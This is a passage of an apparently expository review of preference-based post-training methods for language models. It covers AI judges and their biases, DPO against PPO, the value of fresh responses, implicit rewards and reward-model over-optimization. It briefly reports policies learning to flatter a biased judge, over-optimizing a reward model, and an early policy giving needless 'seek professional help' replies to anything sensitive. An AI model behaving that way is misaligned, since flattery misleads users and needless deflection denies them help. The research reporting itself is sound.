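AI judges have some biases unrelated to quality. When Lee's team swapped the order of two summaries, their largest judge still chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. Averaging over both orders, as Guo's team did, reduces the effect. Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. Step 3.5 Flash builds a length penalty into the judge's score, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 adjusts rewards for length.

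A judge may also prefer writing like its own, which is an obvious worry when the policy judges itself, as in DeepSeek-V4. Lee's experiment offers some reassurance, because in the dialogue task with direct scores, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

Other errors are less visible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI's probability of preferring one response as a substitute for the human probability. If the AI's preferences are biased, collecting more of its labels doesn't correct the bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one, but the judge nearly always picks the flattering one. Training on a million of the judge's labels will then only teach the policy to flatter more reliably.

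Defenders can reply that human raters make systematic mistakes too, as Ziegler's team found when its raters rewarded copying. A developer who notices such a mistake in a judge can rewrite a sentence of the instructions and score everything again, whereas correcting 60,000 human labels takes months. The judge's written reasons may also help reveal the mistake, but they can be unreliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the assumption that a judge rewarded for correct verdicts will learn sound reasons. With only two options, a guess is right half the time. *EnGRICH* (2026) supplements people's choices with their written critiques, so training can also reward a judge for giving similar reasons. Even a limited number of critiques improved results on all seven tests of reward models.

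### Taste that nobody has written down

A rubric can include criteria such as an accurate translation or a mention of the first date. It is much harder to write down what makes a story moving or a joke funny, so learning from readers' choices works better for judging these qualities.

Raychev's experiment suggests that an untrained judge can miss a lot. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the vote-trained reference on only 60% of story pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After training on the reference's verdicts, it agreed on 83%. With judges that answered immediately, training the judge raised the best policy's Elo rating from 476 to 961. The benefit didn't last with reasoning judges. The policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 but then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with the untrained one.

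The reference judge naturally gives higher scores to what it was used to train, and a larger judge or better instructions might narrow the gap. But the votes evidently contained information about stories that the untrained judge lacked.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to recover some of that information in words. One model writes criteria for a prompt, and another uses them to compare two responses. Both models learn from whether the verdict matches a recorded preference. A developer can then read the criteria and correct them, but somebody still has to compare the responses first.

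The case for a reward model fitted to human ratings is therefore narrower than the one Christiano's team made in 2017. A checklist may work better when people can say what they want, though each score takes more compute. When they can't, their choices remain the most direct evidence of what they like. A developer can use those choices to train a judge that reasons or a small model that outputs one number, and the small model is easier to run millions of times.

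## Does the advantage come from the reward model or from fresh responses?

Running a reward model millions of times is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy than DPO can get from the same comparisons. Two large tests compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains the policy against a reward model and was the most popular policy-gradient method for RLHF at the time. PPO produced the better policy in both *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

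PPO uses a separate reward model and fresh responses, and DPO uses neither. Either difference could explain why PPO did better in these comparisons.

Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of the reward model from that of fresh responses. Tang's team used the same loss for stored and fresh responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) added a reward model but kept the stored responses. Guo's team had an AI judge label fresh responses, while *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) added fresh responses without labels. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one simulated rater to label both stored and fresh responses.

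| | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward or preference model fitted to the comparisons** | Fisch and colleagues; Tang and colleagues (shuffled data) | RLHF in Xu and colleagues (chat) and Ivison and colleagues; Tang and colleagues (online) |
| **No such model** | DPO in Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues; Tang and colleagues (offline); Sun and colleagues | Guo and colleagues (AI judge); Song and colleagues (no labels); Sun and colleagues (simulated rater) |

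### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues used four public sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabeled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter model and treated its choices as the truth, in place of human ratings. They then trained two policies with the IPO loss. The first trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The second wrote two new responses to each prompt, a preference model fitted to the same relabeled pairs picked the better one, and the policy trained on these new comparisons.

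The team plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy usually moves further from the reference model when it trains for longer or with a weaker penalty, so comparing two policies at a single moment may only show which has moved more. On every dataset, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimization. The policy trained on fresh responses generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its win rate peaked higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The comparison slightly favoured stored responses, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths with stored responses but only one configuration with fresh ones.

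This test can't show whether the advantage comes from the preference model or from the fresh responses, because the preference model labeled only the fresh responses. The team therefore saved every pair from the online run, about 128,000, along with the preference model's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online policy, apart from small numerical differences. The team then shuffled the pairs and trained again. Overall, training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original stored comparisons, although on general chat it came close to the online result.

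The shuffled run used the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither a wider range of responses nor the preference model's judgement can account for most of the gap. The shuffled run differed only in that its pairs no longer matched the policy training on them. The match doesn't have to be exact, since performance held steady with light shuffling and fell sharply only with heavier shuffling.

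To test whether stored responses are simply too poor to learn from, Tang's team trained a policy on pairs written by the finished online policies, which were much better than it was at the start. Even after 20,000 steps, the policy had improved only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the model as it was before training, probably because the first updates then applied to text the policy was likely to write.

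Policies trained on stored pairs became better at telling winners from losers, picking the right response in 60% to 70% of the stored comparisons. Policies trained on fresh responses picked the right one less than half the time but wrote better responses. A policy can improve at this classification by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as it lowers the loser's more. Razin's team studied this effect, called likelihood displacement. All the policies made the stored winners less probable, and the drop was largest for those trained on stored pairs. The policy is likely to write either response in a fresh pair, so changing their relative probability directly affects its output.

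Timing mattered less in some conditions. When the policy imitated the winner of each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as live sampling. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, also benefited more from shuffled data on two of three tasks, though the gap between ordinary stored comparisons and fresh responses shrank more slowly as policies grew. The experiments used neither leading models nor human raters, so they don't show how large the gap would be today.

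### A response that no comparison covers

Why should it matter whether a policy trains on its own responses? Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for those two responses, the DPO loss is

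log(1 + (b / a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero and a is any positive number. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged the third response. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, and the reference model gives the third response a probability of zero. Xu's team proves that any policy RLHF can reach by fitting the comparisons as well as possible also minimizes the DPO loss, but the reverse isn't true.

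Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, and training might never reach such a strange solution, so the team trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO sometimes raised the probability of a response that appeared in no comparison, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of these responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept the PPO policy from producing them often.

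Song and colleagues object that the three-response example needs raters who never disagree and allows DPO's implicit rewards to be very wrong. They prove that DPO can fail even when those rewards are almost right. Suppose the ideal policy writes the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. If β is 0.1 and DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01, the gap between them is still correct, so the policy predicts the raters' choices between the two perfectly. But it writes them only 54.3% and 36.2% of the time, and writes the third response the other 9.5%.

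RLHF can detect this drift because it samples from the policy. Once the policy starts generating the third response, that response appears in the samples and raises the KL penalty. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on stored responses, so the third response never enters its loss.

Sampling also gives RLHF a limit on its total drift. If every score from the reward model lies between −R and R, then

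KL(policy ‖ reference model) ≤ 2R / β

The proof compares the best policy with the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The best policy must do at least as well on the RLHF objective. Moving away from the reference model can raise the expected reward by at most 2R, so β times the KL divergence can't exceed 2R. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit rewards are unbounded.

Song's team uses this to compare how much each method needs from its data. Let C be the largest ratio between a policy's probability for any response and the reference model's. For both methods, the shortfall from the ideal policy is at most proportional to

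C × √(average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses)

C has to cover every possible policy for DPO but only policies within the KL limit for RLHF, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse and can be much better.

But the limit can be loose. Suppose the reference model writes a bad response once in a million times, and all other responses get a reward of zero. With β at 0.1, a reward model that mistakenly scores the bad response 1 point above the others raises its probability to about 2%. A 2-point error raises it to 99.8%. An error that large is possible when scores range from −1 to 1, and the KL divergence would still be under the limit of 20. Sampling helps a developer measure and restrain drift, but it doesn't correct a badly mistaken reward model.

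This argument is compatible with Tang's finding that coverage doesn't explain the gap. Tang's team tested whether the training data contained the responses an online policy had written. But the policy trained on the shuffled data was a different one and could drift towards responses of its own. None of its training pairs came from its current output, so training couldn't correct that drift.

### Fresh responses without labels

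If sampling helps by limiting drift, fresh responses should be useful even without scores. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which applies the DPO loss to stored comparisons. The policy also writes new responses, but HyPO uses these only to compute the KL penalty, so it needs no reward model.

On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO beat DPO at both model sizes.

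| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results are averages of three runs. For the smaller model, each win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the gain of 4.3 points is uncertain. The reduction in drift is clear at both sizes. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the model before training. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

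HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO had in earlier work. Controlling drift therefore seems to explain part of PPO's advantage, but the policy also benefits from learning which of its fresh responses are better.

### A reward model without fresh responses

Fisch and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, scored both responses in every stored pair, and trained the policy to reproduce the difference between the scores:

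loss = (r(A) − r(B) − β × [log(policy's A / reference's A) − log(policy's B / reference's B)])²

Suppose that one rater chose A over B, but the reward model, trained on similar pairs, predicts that raters would choose A only 70% of the time. Its scores for A and B then differ by 0.85. With β at 0.1, Fisch's method stops raising the odds of A against B once they have grown about 4,900-fold. DPO uses only the single label, so it keeps raising them. IPO also stops, but at the same point for every pair, however strong or weak the preference. Fisch's method needs little more compute than DPO because the developer can calculate all the scores in advance and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

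The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries, again with a separate reward model in place of human raters. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time, so some sets misleadingly favored long summaries and others favored short ones. One version of the method used five reward models, each fitted to data with a different length bias. The policy could match whichever of the five it was closest to, while a penalty kept it near the reference model.

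This approach did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the comparisons were biased, and about as well when they were unbiased. The reward model made training less sensitive to faulty data but did not otherwise improve the policy. Tang's shuffled run is consistent with this, since labels from a preference model helped little there without fresh responses.

Fisch's team also proves that matching the true reward gaps produces the same policy as RLHF if the stored pairs can include every possible response. No real dataset comes close to that, and RLHF avoids the problem by sampling responses from the policy itself.

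### Fresh responses labeled by an AI judge

Guo's method can use the loss from DPO, IPO or SLiC (another direct method), according to the 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that the method outperformed both direct training on stored responses and RLHF.

A policy can therefore learn from fresh responses without a reward model fitted to human comparisons. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh responses, because the judge had also learned things about good writing that weren't in the stored data.

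In many systems that use AI feedback, a policy first imitates answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then receives feedback from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that this difference in strength accounted for virtually all the improvement from the feedback stage. Simply imitating GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing methods that used AI feedback. Some of the apparent benefit of judging fresh responses may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, which a policy could also acquire by imitation.

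### How much the choice of method matters

Xu and colleagues also trained DPO on fresh responses. In each round, the current policy generated new responses, a reward model labeled them, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. They compared this with PPO and ordinary DPO on a safety dataset, using a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate the dataset's safe responses. They measured helpfulness relative to a model released with the dataset.

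| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on fresh responses, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Fresh responses closed the safety gap between DPO and PPO but made DPO less helpful. Both PPO and the last round of DPO used fresh responses and a learned reward model, so the difference in helpfulness must have another cause. PPO samples more often and, unlike DPO, uses the size of each score. Tuning may also matter.

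How closely the stored responses matched the policy also made a big difference. Without the initial step of imitating safe responses, DPO's safety rate was only 55.4%, while PPO's was still 99.5%.

On a dataset of general conversations, a separate reward model gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO trained on stored responses, 0.678 to DPO trained on fresh ones and 0.718 to PPO. By that measure, fresh responses account for about 63% of the gap between DPO on stored responses and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to those of DPO on stored responses by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied. It preferred PPO's answers to those of DPO on fresh responses by 36% to 28%.

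The team's coding experiments had no learned reward model, because test cases could check each program. On difficult competition problems, the starting model solved 15.2%. PPO raised this to 22.4%, but DPO lowered it to zero when trained on stored programs and to 3.2% when it also used fresh ones. Even nearly perfect labels on fresh responses therefore don't guarantee that a direct loss will work. PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from another test, its first configuration cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, but larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. A badly tuned PPO can easily lose to DPO, which may explain some earlier results in DPO's favour.

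To measure how much each part of preference training contributes, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged its results over six categories, such as coding, truthfulness and safety. The average was 56.8 before preference training. DPO lowered it to 51.5 with the worst of 14 datasets and raised it to 61.0 with the best. On the best dataset, PPO reached 62.2 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

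The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The average advantage was statistically significant, but it combines the effects of the reward model and fresh responses.

A better reward model helped little outside mathematics. When the team fitted the 13-billion-parameter reward model to a broader mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it scored slightly worse, 61.6 instead of 62.2. In mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the share of school problems solved from 53% to 58%, and to 62% when the team trained the policy on prompts from the test's own training set. These prompts needed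 no new human labels because the reward model scored the answers, whereas standard DPO can't use prompts that have no labeled responses.

### When fresh responses are worse

A weak policy may have little to learn from its own responses. Sun and colleagues trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored or fresh responses in each round. The stored responses came from a public dataset. The same preference model, PairRM, labeled every pair in place of human raters, so the labels were equally reliable in both conditions. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

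| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7 billion) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from fresh responses. Phi-2 did better with stored ones, though its scores hardly changed in any condition. Zephyr did far better when it started with stored responses and then switched to fresh ones than when it used fresh responses throughout.

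Sun's team suggests that a weak model needs variety first. If it writes two poor answers, choosing the better one reveals little about what a good answer looks like. Once the model can write reasonable answers, comparing them helps it refine what it already does.

The researchers tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points to Zephyr's win rate, while the stored responses added 12.7. In a second round, after a first on stored responses, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points, more stored responses added 3.0, and Zephyr's own fresh responses added 12.5. So in that round, good responses from another model gave about two thirds of the gain that fresh responses did. This doesn't fit easily with Tang's experiment, in which better responses from another policy barely helped.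 The two teams used different models and losses, and Zephyr had already had a round of training on varied responses.

Sun's team also proposes having the rater compare fresh responses with stored ones for the same prompts before each round, then training on whichever kind wins more often. Before training, fresh responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After Zephyr's first round on stored responses, its fresh responses won 66%. The rule picked the better option in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a first round on fresh responses, when the rule wrongly recommended more fresh ones.

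The rule also failed in a test with the SLiC loss. Under the rule, fresh responses should have been the better choice, but Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% after a round of training on stored responses to 12.7% after the next round, on fresh ones. With DPO, the same sequence raised the win rate to 40.6%, so the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of data.

In these experiments the policy wrote a large batch of responses at the start of each round, as in Xu's rounds of DPO, rather than new ones after every update. Tang's lightly shuffled runs suggest that such partly online training can get much of the benefit of fresh responses. It also lets a developer do the writing, labeling and training in separate stages.

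### New labels from old comparisons

Together, these experiments indicate that fresh responses contribute more to the advantage than the reward model does. With stored responses, a reward model mainly protects against faulty data. Fresh responses improve a policy somewhat even without labels, because they let the developer limit its drift, and they usually improve it more when they are labeled. A reward model is only one way to supply those labels, and it can't make a weak policy's responses worth comparing.

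But in Tang's experiment, the preference model that labeled the fresh responses had learned only from the stored comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Tang and colleagues point out, a policy that tries something new receives the true reward for it, so the advantage of online training is no surprise. Here, raters judged none of the new responses, and the preference model had no information about their preferences beyond the comparisons that the other policy trained on directly. Yet the policy that learned through the preference model wrote better responses.

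## How well each method judges responses nobody rated

The policy in Tang's experiment improved because the preference model judged enough new responses correctly. Every method except training on live ratings similarly depends on judging unrated responses well enough. Even DPO, which doesn't score new responses, changes their probability with each training step, and so in effect judges responses nobody has rated.

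### One language model, two scores

A DPO policy's implicit reward can be computed for any response, so researchers can compare it with a separate reward model on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of scorer from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each scorer on one of three comparison datasets (UltraFeedback, Arena or HH-RLHF), then tested how well it identified the preferred response in held-out pairs from that dataset and in pairs from five others.

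On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally well, with the reward model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, but the gap was usually small. The implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst.

Lin's team then changed one thing at a time, using Gemma-2B. In one test, the scorers learned from summaries of Reddit posts and judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B models wrote the responses and GPT-4 chose the winners. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test resembles training, where the prompts stay the same and the policy's responses change.

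A few points of accuracy can matter when the scorer chooses the preferred responses for further training. After ordinary DPO, Gemma-2B had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of DPO on its own fresh responses raised the win rate to 13.9% when the reward model chose the preferred responses, and to 11.1% when the policy's implicit reward did. The experiment used a single small model and an AI judge.

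### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

The gap is odd because the two scorers can share a starting model, comparisons and loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced it to the only difference, how each scorer computes the score. A language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation. A reward model multiplies the representation at the end of the response by one set of weights to get a score. The implicit reward instead adds up the log probabilities of the individual tokens.

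In the simplest case, responses are one token long and training can change only the final weights, so the hidden representations stay fixed. Suppose that a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and that raters preferred "Yes" to "No". The policy starts with probabilities of 0.30 each for "Yes" and "No" and 0.20 each for "Sure" and "Never". If training adds 1 to the score behind "Yes" and subtracts 1 from the score behind "No", their probabilities become 0.62 and 0.08. "Sure" and "Never" both shrink by the same factor, to 0.15. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and comparing them is no better than guessing which one raters would prefer. Razin's team prove that in this setting accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

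For the reward model, the change in a new response's score is proportional to

(similarity to the chosen response) − (similarity to the rejected response)

where similarity is the inner product of two hidden representations. These representations largely encode meaning. "Sure" is close to "Yes", and "Never" is close to "No", so the weights that learned to put "Yes" above "No" also put "Sure" above "Never".

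With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Suppose that after an opening that signals agreement, training raises the probability of "agree" from 0.5 to 0.8. The other continuations now share 0.2 instead of 0.5, so "concur" falls from 0.3 to 0.12. After an opening that signals disagreement, training cuts "disagree" from 0.5 to 0.2, and "object" rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Raters preferred agreement, but the implicit reward is now higher for "object" than for "concur".

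Razin and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, trained both kinds of scorer to prefer agreement, and tested the scorers on paraphrases of those responses. Both scorers ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the reward model was still perfect, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

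Results on real data were more mixed. The team trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics, and averaged their accuracy on three kinds of test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
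| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward model did better than the implicit reward when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on chat, however, the implicit reward was 10 points better than the reward model on mathematics and code. Razin's team leave the explanation to future work. In the last row, both scorers were close to chance, so training on comparisons about mathematics did little to help either of them judge chat or code.

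The two papers' results differ on new pairs from the training dataset. Lin's team found a tie, while Razin's found a 10-point gap on chat. Different training settings may explain this. Lin's tests also covered only chat, instructions and summaries, so they couldn't have shown the implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code.

Razin's team also ruled out some other explanations, including the idea that the implicit reward is less accurate because the same model has to both write and judge answers. They found that one kind of AI judge behaves much like a reward model. This judge is asked whether a response is good, and the score is its probability of answering "Yes".

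When DPO lowers the implicit reward of a good paraphrase, it also makes the policy less likely to write that paraphrase. Razin and colleagues suggest that this dependence on wording may be one reason DPO tends to do worse than RLHF.

### Why a reward model's errors grow

A reward model handles paraphrases better, but its accuracy in the chat test still fell by nearly 9 points. Training can change a policy's responses far more than paraphrasing does. Raters usually compare responses that the policy wrote before training, few of which are very good. Training then makes high-scoring responses common, so the policy produces more of the kind of responses on which the reward model has the least data.

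Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they put down to the lack of data there. The gap was especially large for harmful requests, because raters had picked the more harmful of two responses to explore the model's weaknesses. These comparisons showed what to avoid but contained little about what a sophisticated reply would look like. The policy's harmlessness scores ended up near the top of the range in the data. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek professional help whenever they expressed displeasure.

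Good responses are also harder to tell apart than poor ones, although more training data of the right kind helps. The team's final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of pairs from early models, 70% of pairs from a system that generated several responses and kept the best, and 67% of pairs from policies already trained with RLHF. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the decline.

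### Refitting the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and refit the reward model. Ziegler's team did this 19 times in one training run. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Bai's team and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the whole cycle about once a week. Llama 2's developers also kept their original 1.5 million public comparisons in the training data throughout.

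In Bai's version, raters talked to the best policy so far and compared its responses. The team added these comparisons to the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies against those models. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would also make the next batch of comparisons less varied. To counter this, the team had raters use several versions of the policy during the same period.

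Raters clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with a 52-billion-parameter model, training two policies with identical settings. One policy used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of early responses. The other used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early responses, best-of-several responses and responses from later policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so replacing some comparisons of early responses with comparisons of better ones evidently helped.

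Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of refitting. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the large model labeled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could drift far.

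After one round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. When the researchers refitted the reward model and restarted the policy from its original state each round, the true score stayed positive even at those divergences. The average gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones also narrowed with each round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

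Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons so far worked best. By the fourth round that meant 4,000 comparisons, so part of the advantage came from having more data. Using only the newest 1,000 still worked much better than stopping after the first round, which agrees with Bai's controlled test. Averaging the scores of the reward models from every round was not clearly better than using the latest one, although it did nearly as well as fitting to all the comparisons when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

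The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the flaws it had learned, and it never recovered after over-optimizing twice. Restarting was safer but discarded any useful progress. The experiments used small models and a simulated rater whose standards never changed, so the best number of rounds may be quite different for a large model and human raters.

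Some developers don't refit the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model whose final stage of training used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Bai's project. A public reward model scored the policy's own responses, with a penalty for length, and the developers didn't train on the human comparisons that come with those prompts. No person judged the policy's responses during this stage, so choosing a suitable reward model mattered a great deal.

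### When accuracy fails to predict the policy

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this is a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Ivison had also found, in one experiment, that a much higher RewardBench score didn't lead to a better policy.

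An AI judge's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how good a policy it will train. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the other policy's average score collapsed on tests of general tasks, science, code and following instructions. Raychev and colleagues also trained story-writing policies with successive versions of one judge, and the most accurate version didn't produce the best policy.

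*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) used simulated robots and mazes to compare five ways of fitting a reward model when a simulated rater can answer only 60 questions. The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted the rater's choices on new pairs. But across 12 tasks, the policies trained on their scores performed about equally well, and either matched or fell slightly short of a policy trained on the true reward.

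We can learn little from this result about how reward models handle new behaviour, because the policies trained only on stored recordings. Zhou and Biyik also point out that when the recordings show only expert behaviour, policies trained this way mostly imitate it and largely ignore the reward. To check for this, they trained policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these did worse than policies trained on the true reward, so the rewards had some influence.

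### Correct rankings with scores too close together

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, but policy-gradient training also uses the distances between the scores. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four responses. One reward model scores them −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and another scores them −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Both rank them perfectly, but the second model's scores are 30 times closer to their average, so the policy changes much more slowly.

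Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this spread as reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)², over the policy's own responses to a prompt

The variance is 0.45 for the first reward model and 0.0005 for the second. The team proved that the minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores one very good response far above all the others. This second proof applies to a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable score.

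To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of stored pairs and pairs written by the policy, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

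| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to stored pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. A fitted reward model worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. The advantage didn't last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with a fitted model and could then fall.

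After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, and the researchers designed one to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

The first and third rows of the table also help explain why refitting works. A developer who tested those two reward models on stored comparisons would choose the one fitted only to stored pairs, which scores 76.2% against the other's 63.0%. But that model is less accurate on the responses the policy writes, and it separates them less clearly. Razin's team found that the policy learned poorly from reward models of this kind, which tended to reward responses that weren't really better.

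High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the team used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a single ranking can't show.

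### Errors that do no harm

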